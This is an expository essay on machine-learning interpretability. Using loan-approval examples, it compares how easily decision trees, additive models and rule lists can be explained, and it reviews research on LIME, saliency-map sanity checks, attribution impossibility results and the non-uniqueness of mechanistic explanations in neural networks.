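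Marques-Silva and Ignatiev conclude that it is unrealistic to expect people to answer "why not?" questions about rule lists. That seems right for long lists in the worst case. But NP-completeness describes how difficulty grows as lists get longer, so it doesn't establish how hard a four-line list is. Nor does it mean that computers will struggle with the lists people use. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, criticises the widespread belief that a problem intractable in theory must be intractable in practice.

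Finding out what could change a refusal is much easier with a tree than with a rule list, even in theory, although both can look simple on the page. A program can go through every path in the tree that ends in approval, note the set of the applicant's features that conflict with that path, and discard any set that contains a smaller one. The time this takes grows only moderately with the size of the tree.

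### What one can read from an additive model

In a *generalised additive model*, each feature contributes to the score separately:

score = b + s1(x1) + s2(x2) + … + sm(xm)

Here b is a constant, and each s is a curve that converts the value of one feature into points. The curves can have any shape, so the points for age might rise until 50 and then fall. A person can look at the whole model as a series of graphs, one for each feature.

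This form makes some questions very easy to answer. If an applicant's rent fell and nothing else changed, the change in score would be the difference between two heights on the rent graph. It would be the same for every applicant with that rent, whatever their income. In a tree, the effect of a change in rent can depend on which other tests the applicant has passed.

Other questions take a calculation. Suppose the lender gives up to 4 points for income, 2 for rent and 3 for payment record, and approves applicants with at least 6 points. One applicant gets 1 point for income, 2 for rent and 2 for payment record, a total of 5, so the lender refuses. Which of these facts guarantee the refusal?

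The abductive explanation depends on how many more points the applicant could gain on each feature. They could gain 3 on income, 1 on payment record and none on rent, which already earns full points. Either a better payment record or a modestly higher income would bring the total to 6, so the explanation consists of those two features. Someone who looked only at the sizes of the contributions could get this wrong, because rent contributes as many points as payment record does but is not part of the reason for the refusal.

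The cut-off also makes a feature's effect on the decision depend on all the other features, although its effect on the score does not. One more point for payment record gets this applicant a loan, but it would not change the decision for an applicant with a total of 3. The graphs directly show only a feature's effect on the score.

Some other questions cannot be answered by any calculation from the curves. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Leblanc, 2023) notes that a predictor does not show which training examples influenced it most. It illustrates the general problem with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that look very different when plotted but have almost the same regression line, so even a correct reading of the line does not show what the data looked like. The paper also notes that even if a model leaves out a protected attribute,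 its other features may carry the same information in ways that nobody has noticed. Reading the model shows exactly how it uses those features, but checking whether its predictions are fair also requires data about people.

### Interpretability as ease of answering questions

These cases suggest a compromise between the two views. An additive model makes it easy to see how one feature affects the score, regardless of anyone's opinion, but other questions about the model remain hard to answer. We could therefore say that interpretability is a real property of a model, defined as how easily one can answer a certain class of questions from it. Solubility is similarly a real property of salt, even though salt dissolves well in water and hardly at all in oil.

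Rudin is closer to this position than her paper's title suggests. She says that interpretability has no all-purpose definition and that models range from fully transparent to lightly constrained. A lightly constrained model might be one whose output never falls when a certain feature rises. A very complicated model could satisfy this constraint for income. An applicant would then know that a higher income could never count against them, even if nobody could follow the rest of the calculation.

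Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, define interpretability mathematically. They define an *explainability query* as a question about what a model does on an input, some of whose values may be unspecified. They compare classes of models, such as all trees or all neural networks, by how hard the query is to answer for members of each class. One class is more interpretable than another only with respect to a particular query, when that query belongs to an easier complexity class for the first than for the second.

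The following table applies this approach to three kinds of model with yes-or-no features and two possible decisions. "Easy" means that the time needed grows only as a polynomial in the size of the model. "Hard" means that no known method is efficient in every case.

| Question | Tree | Additive model with a cut-off | Rule list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these facts guarantee the decision? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
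| What is the smallest number of facts that guarantees it? | Hard | Easy | Hard |
| Could any change of features alter the decision? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What share of all possible inputs does the model approve? | Easy | Hard | Hard |

The second and fourth rows put trees and additive models in opposite orders. For an additive model, one can find the smallest set of facts by setting features free one at a time, starting with those that could change the score least. For a tree, the set has to include at least one fact that blocks each path to the other decision, and choosing the fewest facts that block them all is a hard covering problem. (It remains easy to find a set from which one cannot remove anything, by starting with the path and trying to drop each fact in turn.)

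Counting the inputs a model approves, however, is easier with a tree than with an additive model. Half of all possible inputs to the tree for homes and guarantors end at its first approval and a quarter at its second, so the tree approves three-quarters. The same addition works for a tree of any size. In an additive model, many different combinations can reach the cut-off, and no one knows an efficient way to count them exactly if the points can be any numbers. So whether trees or additive models are more interpretable depends on what one wants to know.

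One objection is that this measures how easily a computer can answer the questions. A tree with a million branches would count as interpretable for the easy queries because a program could answer them quickly, although no person could read the tree. Every question in the table is hard for the class of models that includes the four rules from CORELS, but a person can answer them all for those four rules with a pencil. The measure compares how hard the questions become as models in each class get larger, so it can't replace a judgement about whether a particular reader can understand a particular model.

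Leblanc defines a predictor as interpretable to the extent that a given person can understand its decision process by considering the predictor alone. He concludes that interpretability is subjective. However, one could test whether a given person can answer a specific question from the model in five minutes, and the result would not be a matter of opinion even if it varied from person to person.

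Both sides are more confident than the evidence of this kind justifies. Rudin relies on the psychological finding that people can keep only about seven items in mind at once, which favours small models. The tic-tac-toe path has five facts, which is within that limit. But finding the two that matter means considering eight combinations of the other three, which is a different skill from remembering five facts. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev say most people could not do this by looking at the tree. They may well be right, but their experiments measured redundancy in models and did not involve human readers.

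Afroogh and colleagues cite work by Kaur and colleagues, who found that people can misunderstand and place too much trust in interpretability tools, including InterpretML, a toolkit for interpretable models. Even trained professionals may misread the visualisations. This is a reason not to assume that people will read a model correctly just because it is possible to do so. We can't infer from this finding how well an applicant would understand a decision tree with two tests.

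Rudin's recommendation is more convincing when it rests on how hard exact explanations are to find, and this argument holds even if separate explanations can be right. With a small tree, a program can find an exact reason for a decision almost instantly, and a person can then check that reason against the tree. For other models, the difficulty varies. According to Marques-Silva's 2026 survey, logic programs can now give exact explanations of fairly complex ensembles, which combine the outputs of many simpler models. Contrary to Rudin's argument, these explanations are true of the black box and much shorter than it. But complex neural networks remain a key challenge, and Marques-Silva sees no improvement since the first experiments with exact abductive explanations for them in 2019. Some researchers have therefore settled for explanations that hold only for inputs within a certain distance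 of the one in question.

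## Explaining a black box by a separate method

A program that finds exact reasons for a decision tree's output needs access to the tree. A refused applicant's lawyer usually has no such access because the lender keeps its model secret, and a regulator who obtains the model may find only millions of weights that no one can interpret. But if the lender lets outsiders submit made-up applications and see the results, they can still learn a lot about how the model behaves, for example by resubmitting the applicant's details with a different rent and checking whether the score changes.

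Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming*, call this having only *query access* to f. An explainer that needs nothing more is *model-agnostic*, since it works the same way on a tree, a neural network or a secret formula. The function view suits this case well, because an explainer that takes f as an argument must be able to run f but doesn't need to see inside it. The property view is less useful here, because even if a secret model contains its own explanation, the person asking cannot read it.

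The lender can therefore choose its predictor for accuracy and its explainer for the questions that applicants ask, and can replace either without changing the other. An analyst can also use one explainer to compare very different predictors. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). In their experiments, people without expertise in machine learning were able to use LIME's explanations to pick which of two classifiers generalised better to the real world.

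### Four problems about black boxes

In a 2018 survey of methods for explaining black boxes, Riccardo Guidotti and colleagues distinguished four problems.

- *Explaining the model* means finding an interpretable model that imitates the black box as a whole, such as a small tree fitted to the lender's scores.
- *Explaining an outcome* means accounting for one output, such as one applicant's refusal.
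- *Inspecting the model* means showing some aspect of its behaviour, such as how the average score changes with income.
- *Designing a transparent model* means training an interpretable predictor from the start.

Designing a transparent model is a prediction problem with a restriction on the form of f, and there is no black box to explain. The resulting model may still need an explainer, as the redundant paths in decision trees showed. The other problems all start with a trained f.

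A surrogate tree fitted to explain a whole model can sometimes also explain one applicant's outcome, if we follow the applicant's path through the tree. Páez considers this approach in *Axe the X in XAI* and objects that it gives up on truth from the start because, as Rudin argued, the surrogate differs from the original. He would accept a surrogate that is "true enough" to help people use the system, but he doubts that it meets the standard of a scientific explanation. To explain a single outcome, though, a surrogate only has to be accurate for inputs like this applicant's, and LIME relies on this.

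### LIME step by step

Suppose the lender's predictor returns 1 (approve) for incomes of at least 1.5 and 0 (refuse) for lower ones, whatever the rent. The analyst doesn't know this rule and can only submit applications. LIME explains the refusal of the applicant at (1, 1) in four steps.

1. *Sample near the input.* LIME makes up applicants who resemble the real one. Suppose that their incomes are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. (LIME would draw them at random and vary the rent too, but even spacing and a fixed rent keep the arithmetic short.)
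2. *Query the predictor.* The lender's decisions for these five are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1.
3. *Weight by distance.* Closer applicants count for more. Suppose that the applicant's own case has a weight of 1, incomes 0.5 away have a weight of 1/2, and incomes 1 away have a weight of 1/8.
4. *Fit a simple model.* The straight line with the smallest weighted squared error has a slope of 0.75.

That slope is the explanation. It means that near this applicant, one more unit of income adds about 0.75 to the output. The explanation is only an approximation, since the line gives the applicant 0.28 and the lender gives 0. It also depends on how the analyst carried out the steps.

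| Samples and weights | Coefficient of income |
|---|---|
| Incomes from 0 to 2, weighted as above | 0.75 |
| Incomes from 0 to 2, equal weights | 0.6 |
| Incomes of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, equal weights | 1 |
| Incomes from 0.8 to 1.2 | 0 |

The lender makes the same decisions in every row, so these choices are part of the explainer, not the predictor. The coefficient of 0 is correct for small changes, because an applicant with an income of 1.2 would still be refused. The other rows use samples from both sides of the cut-off, so their coefficients show that a larger rise would help. An applicant who sees one of these coefficients without the range of incomes used to calculate it can't tell whether it describes a small change or a larger one.

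The analyst also chooses what the line should fit. Many classifiers return a probability, and LIME fits its line to that. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that a line can predict values below 0 or above 1, which no probability can have. Fitting the log odds avoids this, but the coefficients then relate less directly to the decision. Suppose a lender's log odds of approval equal the applicant's income. Income has a coefficient of 1 for everyone on the log-odds scale, but on the probability scale its coefficient for small changes is 0.25 at an income of 0 and about 0.05 at an income of 3.

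*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) emphasises that random sampling adds some uncertainty. If the made-up applicants' rents vary at random, a few high rents may happen to fall where the line predicts too low a score. Rent would then get a positive coefficient, although the lender ignores it. None of this would matter for the lender that returns income as the score, because a line fits that predictor perfectly. Every reasonable sample would give 1 for income and 0 for rent, apart from the effect of any penalty for complexity. The explainer's choices matter most for complicated predictors, which people most want explained.

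### Saliency maps of untrained networks

An explanation depends partly on the explainer, and in principle it could depend on the explainer alone and not on the model. Someone who told every applicant refused by any lender "your income was too low" would sometimes be right, but would not be describing any lender's model. One can detect such an explainer by changing the model and checking whether the explanation changes.

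In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested methods that produce saliency maps for image classifiers. A *saliency map* is a feature attribution for an image, usually drawn as a heat map of the pixels that mattered. These methods need more than query access because they use gradients from inside the network, but they are still separate procedures run on a trained model.

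The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if a map shows what a network has learned, it should change a great deal. Their largest network was Inception v3, trained to recognise objects in photographs, which they randomised in 17 stages. They also used smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothes.

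Maps of the plain gradient changed, and so did those from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network, did not change, however much of the network was random. The method's output was therefore almost independent of f. Its maps also looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no trained model.

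After randomisation, the Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of the bird in the photograph, but the signs of the numbers were scrambled, so pixels that had counted for the classification might now count against it. The outline remains because Integrated Gradients roughly multiplies each pixel's value by a gradient. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are 0 and stay 0 in the map, so the digit's shape appears whatever the network has learned.

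In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on data whose labels they had shuffled. The networks memorised more than 95 per cent of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant, and an analyst could easily have mistaken the maps from Integrated Gradients for those of a network trained on the correct labels.

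### What passing or failing the test means

These experiments are eight years old, and Dembinsky and colleagues list weight randomisation among the established measures of faithfulness. Some newer methods still fail this test. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), the SplitLRP method gave almost the same maps after its developers randomised the last three layers of an image classifier (rank correlation of about 1.00).

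A fixed standard for how much a map should change would be hard to justify, because even two untrained networks may give similar maps. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which concerns models of weather and other earth systems, therefore also compares networks randomised with different seeds. With Integrated Gradients, the random models' explanations resembled one another more than they resembled the trained model's, so training had some effect on the explanations.

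The test images also matter. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave visibly different maps for a random network, so it passed the sanity check. When an image shows a single object on a plain background, there is little else for a map to highlight, so the 2018 failures may depend on the images as well as the method. However, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) again found that the methods that leave gradients unmodified were sensitive to the weights.

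The weight randomisation test has to be interpreted slightly differently for a model-agnostic explainer, because weights can affect its explanations only through the model's outputs. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tests a method that explains how close together a network places two inputs, such as a bee and a fly. Randomising the first layer reduced the correlation with the original explanation to between 0.09 and 0.30. Randomising only the fourth layer left it at 0.92. That result is correct if the network's outputs also changed little, but one would have to measure the change to know.

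An explainer can also fail by giving a different explanation when the model's behaviour has not changed. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes a test by Kindermans and colleagues, who added a constant to the inputs of a network in a way that left its output unchanged. Some saliency maps changed anyway. Suppose the lender records every income as 5 higher and subtracts the 5 again inside the formula. An applicant with an income of 1 gets the same score, and the gradient is still 1, but the product of input and gradient rises from 1 to 6.

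### A watermark on cats and dogs

People often use saliency maps to find out whether a network has learned a *shortcut*, such as recognising horses by a photographer's watermark. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested this use by training networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third.

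The networks trained on images where the watermark went with dogs did use it as a clue. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.92 on new images with the same pattern, but only 0.79 when the watermark no longer went with dogs. An explainer that is good at finding shortcuts should therefore have highlighted the watermark much more for these networks than for those trained on images where it appeared equally often on cats and dogs.

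The five attribution methods that Clark and colleagues tried barely made this distinction. Adding a watermark to a test image roughly doubled the importance the methods gave that area relative to the rest of the image, whichever network they were explaining. The presence of a watermark accounted for 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in this ratio. When Clark and colleagues compared networks trained on the two kinds of watermarked data, whether the watermark had been a clue in training accounted for only 2 or 3 per cent.

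Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect how conspicuous something is in the image and depend little on the model. This conclusion goes slightly beyond what the experiment shows. Networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean images but 0.85 when most of the dog images had a watermark, so the watermark evidently affected their outputs, and a faithful map might well highlight it. A network trained on watermarked images of both cats and dogs may also use those pixels to detect what lies underneath. The researchers also ignored the signs of the attributions, although in the 2018 experiments the signs were the part of Integrated Gradients that changed with the weights.

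Another of their results is harder to explain this way. They repeated the study with the colour scale reversed, so that bright pixels had low numbers. The pictures showed the same things and the networks did equally well. Yet two of the methods, Gradient SHAP and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. This is probably another effect of the comparison used in attribution, since a pixel value of 0 meant black before the reversal and white after it.

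### Thirty thousand networks

Comparing a trained network with a random one is an extreme case. Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, studied the ordinary differences between trained networks. They used an existing collection of 30,000 small image classifiers that differed in their *hyperparameters*, the settings chosen before training, such as the optimisation method. For the same image, they estimated how much changing a hyperparameter changed the prediction and how much it changed the saliency map. The study was observational because they did not train the networks themselves, but the collection's creators had chosen the hyperparameters at random.

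For comparison, Karimi and colleagues included an artificial explainer that repeats the prediction, so the two effects match perfectly. The correlation was only moderate for the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. They then shuffled the predictions and recalculated the maps to try to separate the influence that passes through the prediction from the influence that bypasses it. For Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image, most of the influence bypassed the prediction. All four methods fell further short of the artificial explainer for the most accurate networks. They find this especially worrying because people are more likely to deploy those networks.

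However, a good explainer should not meet this standard, because two models can give the same prediction for different reasons, as do the lender that scores by income and the one that scores by rent. Hyperparameters can also change how a network reaches an answer without changing the answer, and Karimi and colleagues count the resulting change in the saliency map as influence that bypasses the prediction. Accurate networks agree more often about the answer, so we would expect the gap to widen somewhat even with a perfect explainer. The study shows that saliency maps do not depend on the output alone. To find out whether they reflect anything else about the network, one has to compare them with its behavior on other inputs.

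### Questions that attributions cannot answer

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) made that comparison in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, first in theory and then by experiment. They asked whether someone who sees an attribution can work out how the model would respond to a modest change in one feature. For example, a refused applicant wants to know whether a higher income would raise their score, and a hospital wants to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis.

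Their main theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if the numbers it assigns to the features add up to the difference between the model's output for the input being explained and its average output for the reference data. It is *linear* if, for any model that adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's number depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

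Three lenders that score applicants on income alone illustrate the theorem. Each lender's score changes linearly between the values below. The attribution compares an applicant whose income is 1 with someone whose income is 0. Because income is the only feature, completeness requires its attribution to equal the difference between their two scores.

| Income | Lender A | Lender B | Lender C |
|---|---|---|---|
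| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 (the applicant) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Attribution to income | +1 | +1 | −2 |

Lenders A and B have the same attribution, but a slightly higher income would raise the applicant's score with A and lower it with B. Lenders A and C treat everyone with an income near 1 the same way, but their attributions have opposite signs. So the applicant cannot work out what to do from the size or sign of the attribution.

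Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is always possible if the class of models is rich enough, as it is for neural networks of reasonable size. Choose any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution. By adjusting the model further away, where some of the reference data lie, one can build a model that has both. Suppose that someone uses attributions to decide between two possible behaviours. Their *specificity* is the chance of a correct verdict when the model behaves in the first way, and their *sensitivity* is the chance when it behaves in the second, taking the worst case among the models that could be involved. The theorem states that

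specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Someone who flips a coin achieves a half for each, so an attribution cannot guarantee better results than guessing.

The theorem is about guarantees, so it doesn't establish how often attributions mislead people about the models that training actually produces. To study this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They measured a feature's true effect by moving it up and down by as much as a tenth of its range and recording the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem does not cover, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

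The theorem doesn't apply to linear predictors, for which all these methods give the right answer, or to the gradient when the change in question is small enough. More importantly, an analyst can still answer the applicant's question by changing the income and querying the model again. If the analyst knows a limit on how steeply the output can change, Bilodeau and colleagues can calculate how many queries are enough. When the output can change no faster than the feature, by their formula five random queries can detect, with a sensitivity above 90 per cent, whether a 5 per cent change in one feature can move the output by more than 1 per cent. For ten features changing together, it takes about 20,000 queries.

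The preprint *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" here means that the ranking covers all the features, not that scores add up to a total. The proof relies on the fact that equally good models can use correlated features differently. If a lender retrains its model and the new one relies on rent where the old one relied on income, a faithful ranking has to change. The instability then comes from the models, and an explainer that ranked the features the same way for both would be misleading.

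### Whether separation is at fault

These failures are a good practical reason to prefer an interpretable model where one is accurate enough, because people can then read the predictor itself, as Rudin recommends, and there is no second procedure to go wrong. But they aren't evidence that explanation and prediction are the same task, and most of the experiments would make no sense if they were. Adebayo and colleagues ran several explainers on the same network, and the gradient responded to its weights while Guided Backpropagation didn't. Since the network was the same in both cases, the fault must lie with Guided Backpropagation.

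The function view does not guarantee that explainers will be good. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt and colleagues say that a post-hoc method is a statistic of a function whether or not it is useful, and that showing it is faithful is a separate task. The impossibility theorem is likewise an objection to using particular numbers to answer a particular question. Repeated querying does answer that question, and it is itself a separate procedure that needs only query access.

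Researchers can also build error estimates into a model-agnostic explainer. Koriche and colleagues say that most such methods, including LIME, offer no guarantees and often return incorrect explanations. Their own method looks for a short list of the applicant's features that nearly determines the decision. A list's error is the probability that someone who shares those features would get a different decision. Suppose a lender approves anyone with a home or a guarantor, and refuses an applicant who has neither. If a tenth of the people without homes have guarantors, the explanation "you have no home" has an error of 0.1. The method estimates such errors from a sample of queries and bounds how far off the estimates are likely to be. In their experiments, it was more precise than Anchors, an established method that also explains decisions by short rules.

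These results limit how independently one can choose an explainer. Bilodeau and colleagues found no way to know in advance which attribution method would work for a given task without substantial knowledge of the model and data. Even repeated querying is reliable only if there is a limit on how steeply the model's output can change. Without that limit, a lender's model could refuse everyone whose rent falls within a very narrow range, and an outsider might submit thousands of applications without finding that range. Someone who can only query the model has to assume such a limit exists, which gives a regulator a reason to ask for the network itself.

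## Whether a neural network contains one true explanation

Suppose the regulator has the network and all its weights, and may change any unit inside it. A defender of the property view can now go further than with decision trees, and claim that the network carries out a particular algorithm, which is its explanation regardless of what anyone asks or whether anyone can understand it. On this view, called *mechanistic realism*, the researcher's task is to find that algorithm.

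The two networks that score applicants by income give the same scores, but the second adds the rent and then subtracts it again. An engineer can tell them apart by looking inside, and the result doesn't depend on the engineer's purposes, which makes it appealing to think that a network contains one true explanation. Mechanistic interpretability looks for facts of this kind in networks that learned their steps in training rather than having them written by a programmer.

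### The case for explanations inside networks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend this position in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, starting from generalisation. A network that does well on new cases must have picked up regularities in its training data. Regularities make data compressible. For example, a pendulum's equation and starting position are enough to work out all its later positions. They argue that the structure that forms inside a network as it learns such regularities is an implicit explanation of its behaviour. They use the term *ur-explanation* for the ideal account of what the network does on some range of inputs, in terms of the structures it has learned. They allow that a network may also have memorised some answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb, which would make its ur-explanation less interesting.

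They therefore use a stricter standard of faithfulness. An explanation is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is *explanatorily* faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's *activations* at every layer. Activations are the numbers a network's units produce for a given input. "The score is your income" is behaviourally faithful to both of the networks above, but it leaves out the second network's intermediate steps involving rent.

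Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt the *no miracles argument* from the philosophy of science to argue that researchers can find ur-explanations. According to this argument, theories that make accurate new predictions are probably close to the truth, because otherwise their success would be a miracle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi infer that since networks predict new cases well, what they represent internally probably corresponds to real things in the world. They also infer that if a researcher's explanation correctly predicts a network's activations layer by layer, it is probably close to the ur-explanation.

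The claim about the world is the weaker of the two, because some models predict orbits accurately without having learned Newtonian mechanics. Those models don't count against the claim about the researcher's explanation, which concerns only what the network computes. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that ur-explanations are unique. This does not follow, because even if a successful explanation is probably close to the truth, two incompatible explanations might be equally successful.

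Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation depends on who wants it. Someone who needs a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs more precision than someone who wants to steer a model roughly, and researchers can measure precision in different ways. This brings their position closer to the function view than the term "ur-explanation" suggests, because the right description of the algorithm depends on people's purposes, even though the algorithm itself may be in the network regardless of them.

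### Testing an algorithm by swapping activations

The usual standard for deciding whether a network implements a proposed algorithm is *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if one can translate the network's internal states into values of the algorithm's variables such that changing a state has the same effect as changing the matching variable.

For example, a researcher might propose that the inner unit in the second income network holds the sum of income and rent, and that the network then subtracts the rent. To test this, the researcher runs the network on someone with an income of 1 and a rent of 2, which gives the unit an activation of 3, then copies that 3 into a run for the applicant whose income and rent are both 1. The network returns 3 − 1 = 2, as the proposal predicts. If the unit had held income alone and passed it to the output, the result would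 have stayed at 1, because both people have an income of 1.

This kind of swap is an *interchange intervention*. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts.

### Two routes, each enough by itself

Realism also requires *identifiability*, which means that the available evidence singles out one explanation among those allowed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a very small example in which it doesn't, which can be adapted to a loan decision. A network has one input, X, which is 1 if the applicant owns a home and 0 otherwise. Two inner units each copy it, and the network approves the loan if either unit is 1:

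A = X

B = X

output = A or B

Researchers often explain a behaviour by finding a *circuit*, a part of the network that can produce the behaviour alone. They can test a circuit by setting every unit outside it to 0 and checking whether the outputs change. The circuit containing only A passes this test, because with B at 0 the output equals A, which equals X. The circuit containing only B passes for the same reason, and the circuit containing both also passes. A circuit with neither unit refuses everyone, so it is wrong about every homeowner.

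Three explanations therefore fit perfectly. A and B tie as the smallest, and no preference that treats the two units alike can break the tie, because swapping the units leaves the network the same. But the three explanations predict different results if an engineer sets one of the units by hand.

| Test | Network | Only A | Only B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home, nothing changed | Approve | Approve | Approve | Approve |
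| No home, nothing changed | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| No home, A set to 1 | Approve | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| No home, B set to 1 | Approve | Refuse | Approve | Approve |

Only the circuit with both units matches the network in every row. The network always had a definite mechanism, with two routes from home ownership to approval, but the original test was too weak to find it.

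This is a case of *overdetermination*, in which a system contains several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the behaviour. It differs from *underspecification*, in which many explanations fit the observed behaviour but some may describe nothing in the system. For example, the explanation "the score is your rent" fitted the income lender's score for the applicant at (1, 1), although that lender never used rent. The explanation "only A" is wrong in a different way, because route A exists but so does another route.

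For underspecification, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends limiting which explanations are allowed. For overdetermination, it recommends asking richer questions, usually through more targeted interventions. Overdetermination is a practical problem in large networks. Researchers have disabled components that had seemed causally important and found that the behaviour did not change because other parts of the network compensated, which they call the *hydra effect*.

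### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for them to check possible explanations exhaustively. They trained their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR with simple logical steps is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check for "the first but not the second" and for "the second but not the first", and accept either. A mechanistic explanation has to specify which steps the network takes and which units carry them out.

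The researchers first tested every circuit in the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly when run alone. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates that were consistent with the units' activations, and found an average of 536 per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. They also searched in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of units that behaved like the algorithm's steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 mappings with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

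As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the number did not change significantly beyond four gates.

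These totals probably overstate the number of serious rival explanations, because the search counts a circuit and the same circuit with a harmless extra connection as two, although they are nearly identical. Two algorithms with different intermediate steps also both achieved perfect accuracy in the same network. That finding is harder to dismiss, because such accuracy is the usual evidence that a network implements an algorithm.

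It is unclear how far this extends to large models. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. The whole network must have at least that many if its earlier layers contain a valid circuit, but those layers were too large to search. The researchers accept that language models may be different, but say anyone who thinks the problem disappears at larger scales needs to demonstrate it.

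### Finding algorithms in random networks

Researchers have also applied the weight randomisation test, which is used to check saliency maps, to methods for studying a network's internal computations. A method fails the test if it finds a learned algorithm in a network with random weights.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues applied it to causal abstraction in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). A network may spread one variable over many units, so researchers use an *alignment map* to convert a layer's activations into a new list of numbers, then look for the variable there. The map must be reversible so that, after a swap, they can convert the numbers back and let the network continue. Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

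Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task is a perfect abstraction of any network that solves the task, under assumptions they consider reasonable. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer. Another is that for each layer and each possible output, some pattern of activations leads to that output. Roughly speaking, a complicated enough map can then identify the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would do, and set new activations that make the rest of the network produce the same result. Because the map itself can carry out the algorithm, a perfect score is no evidence about how the network works.

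The proof shows only that such maps exist, but Sutter and colleagues also trained some. One task was to predict the next word of a sentence. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, for example, the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. The researchers tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With non-linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent on randomly initialised models of every size, although these models could not do the task.

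Linear maps gave a more believable result, because in the largest model they came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance on the task. The non-linear maps also failed when the test sentences used names missing from the maps' training data, which suggests they had partly memorised the names.

A realist could therefore allow only simple maps and require them to work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues agree that generalisation should be crucial, but they know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Allowing only linear maps is justified only if networks encode the relevant information linearly, and there is strong evidence that they do not always do so.

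*Sparse autoencoders* raise a similar problem. They rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of many features, with only a few active at once, in the hope that each feature will stand for one recognisable concept. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that using them already assumes the network's features are sparse and linear. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to randomly initialised transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They still found features that seemed interpretable, and automated measures of interpretability did not distinguish these networks from trained ones. A feature that looks meaningful is therefore weak evidence that the network learned the concept.

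### A control experiment with BERT

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses random networks as a control group. Its main experiment concerns BERT, a language model, and a method called *probing*, in which a researcher trains a simple classifier to predict something from a layer's activations. Here the classifier had to predict whether a sentence from the film site IMDb was positive or negative. The researchers trained probes on 1,000 sentences for each layer of BERT, and did the same for 100 copies of BERT with random weights. They then calculated, for each layer,

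p = (1 + number of random copies that did at least as well) / 101

To get below the usual threshold of 0.05, a trained layer can be matched or beaten by at most four of the random copies.

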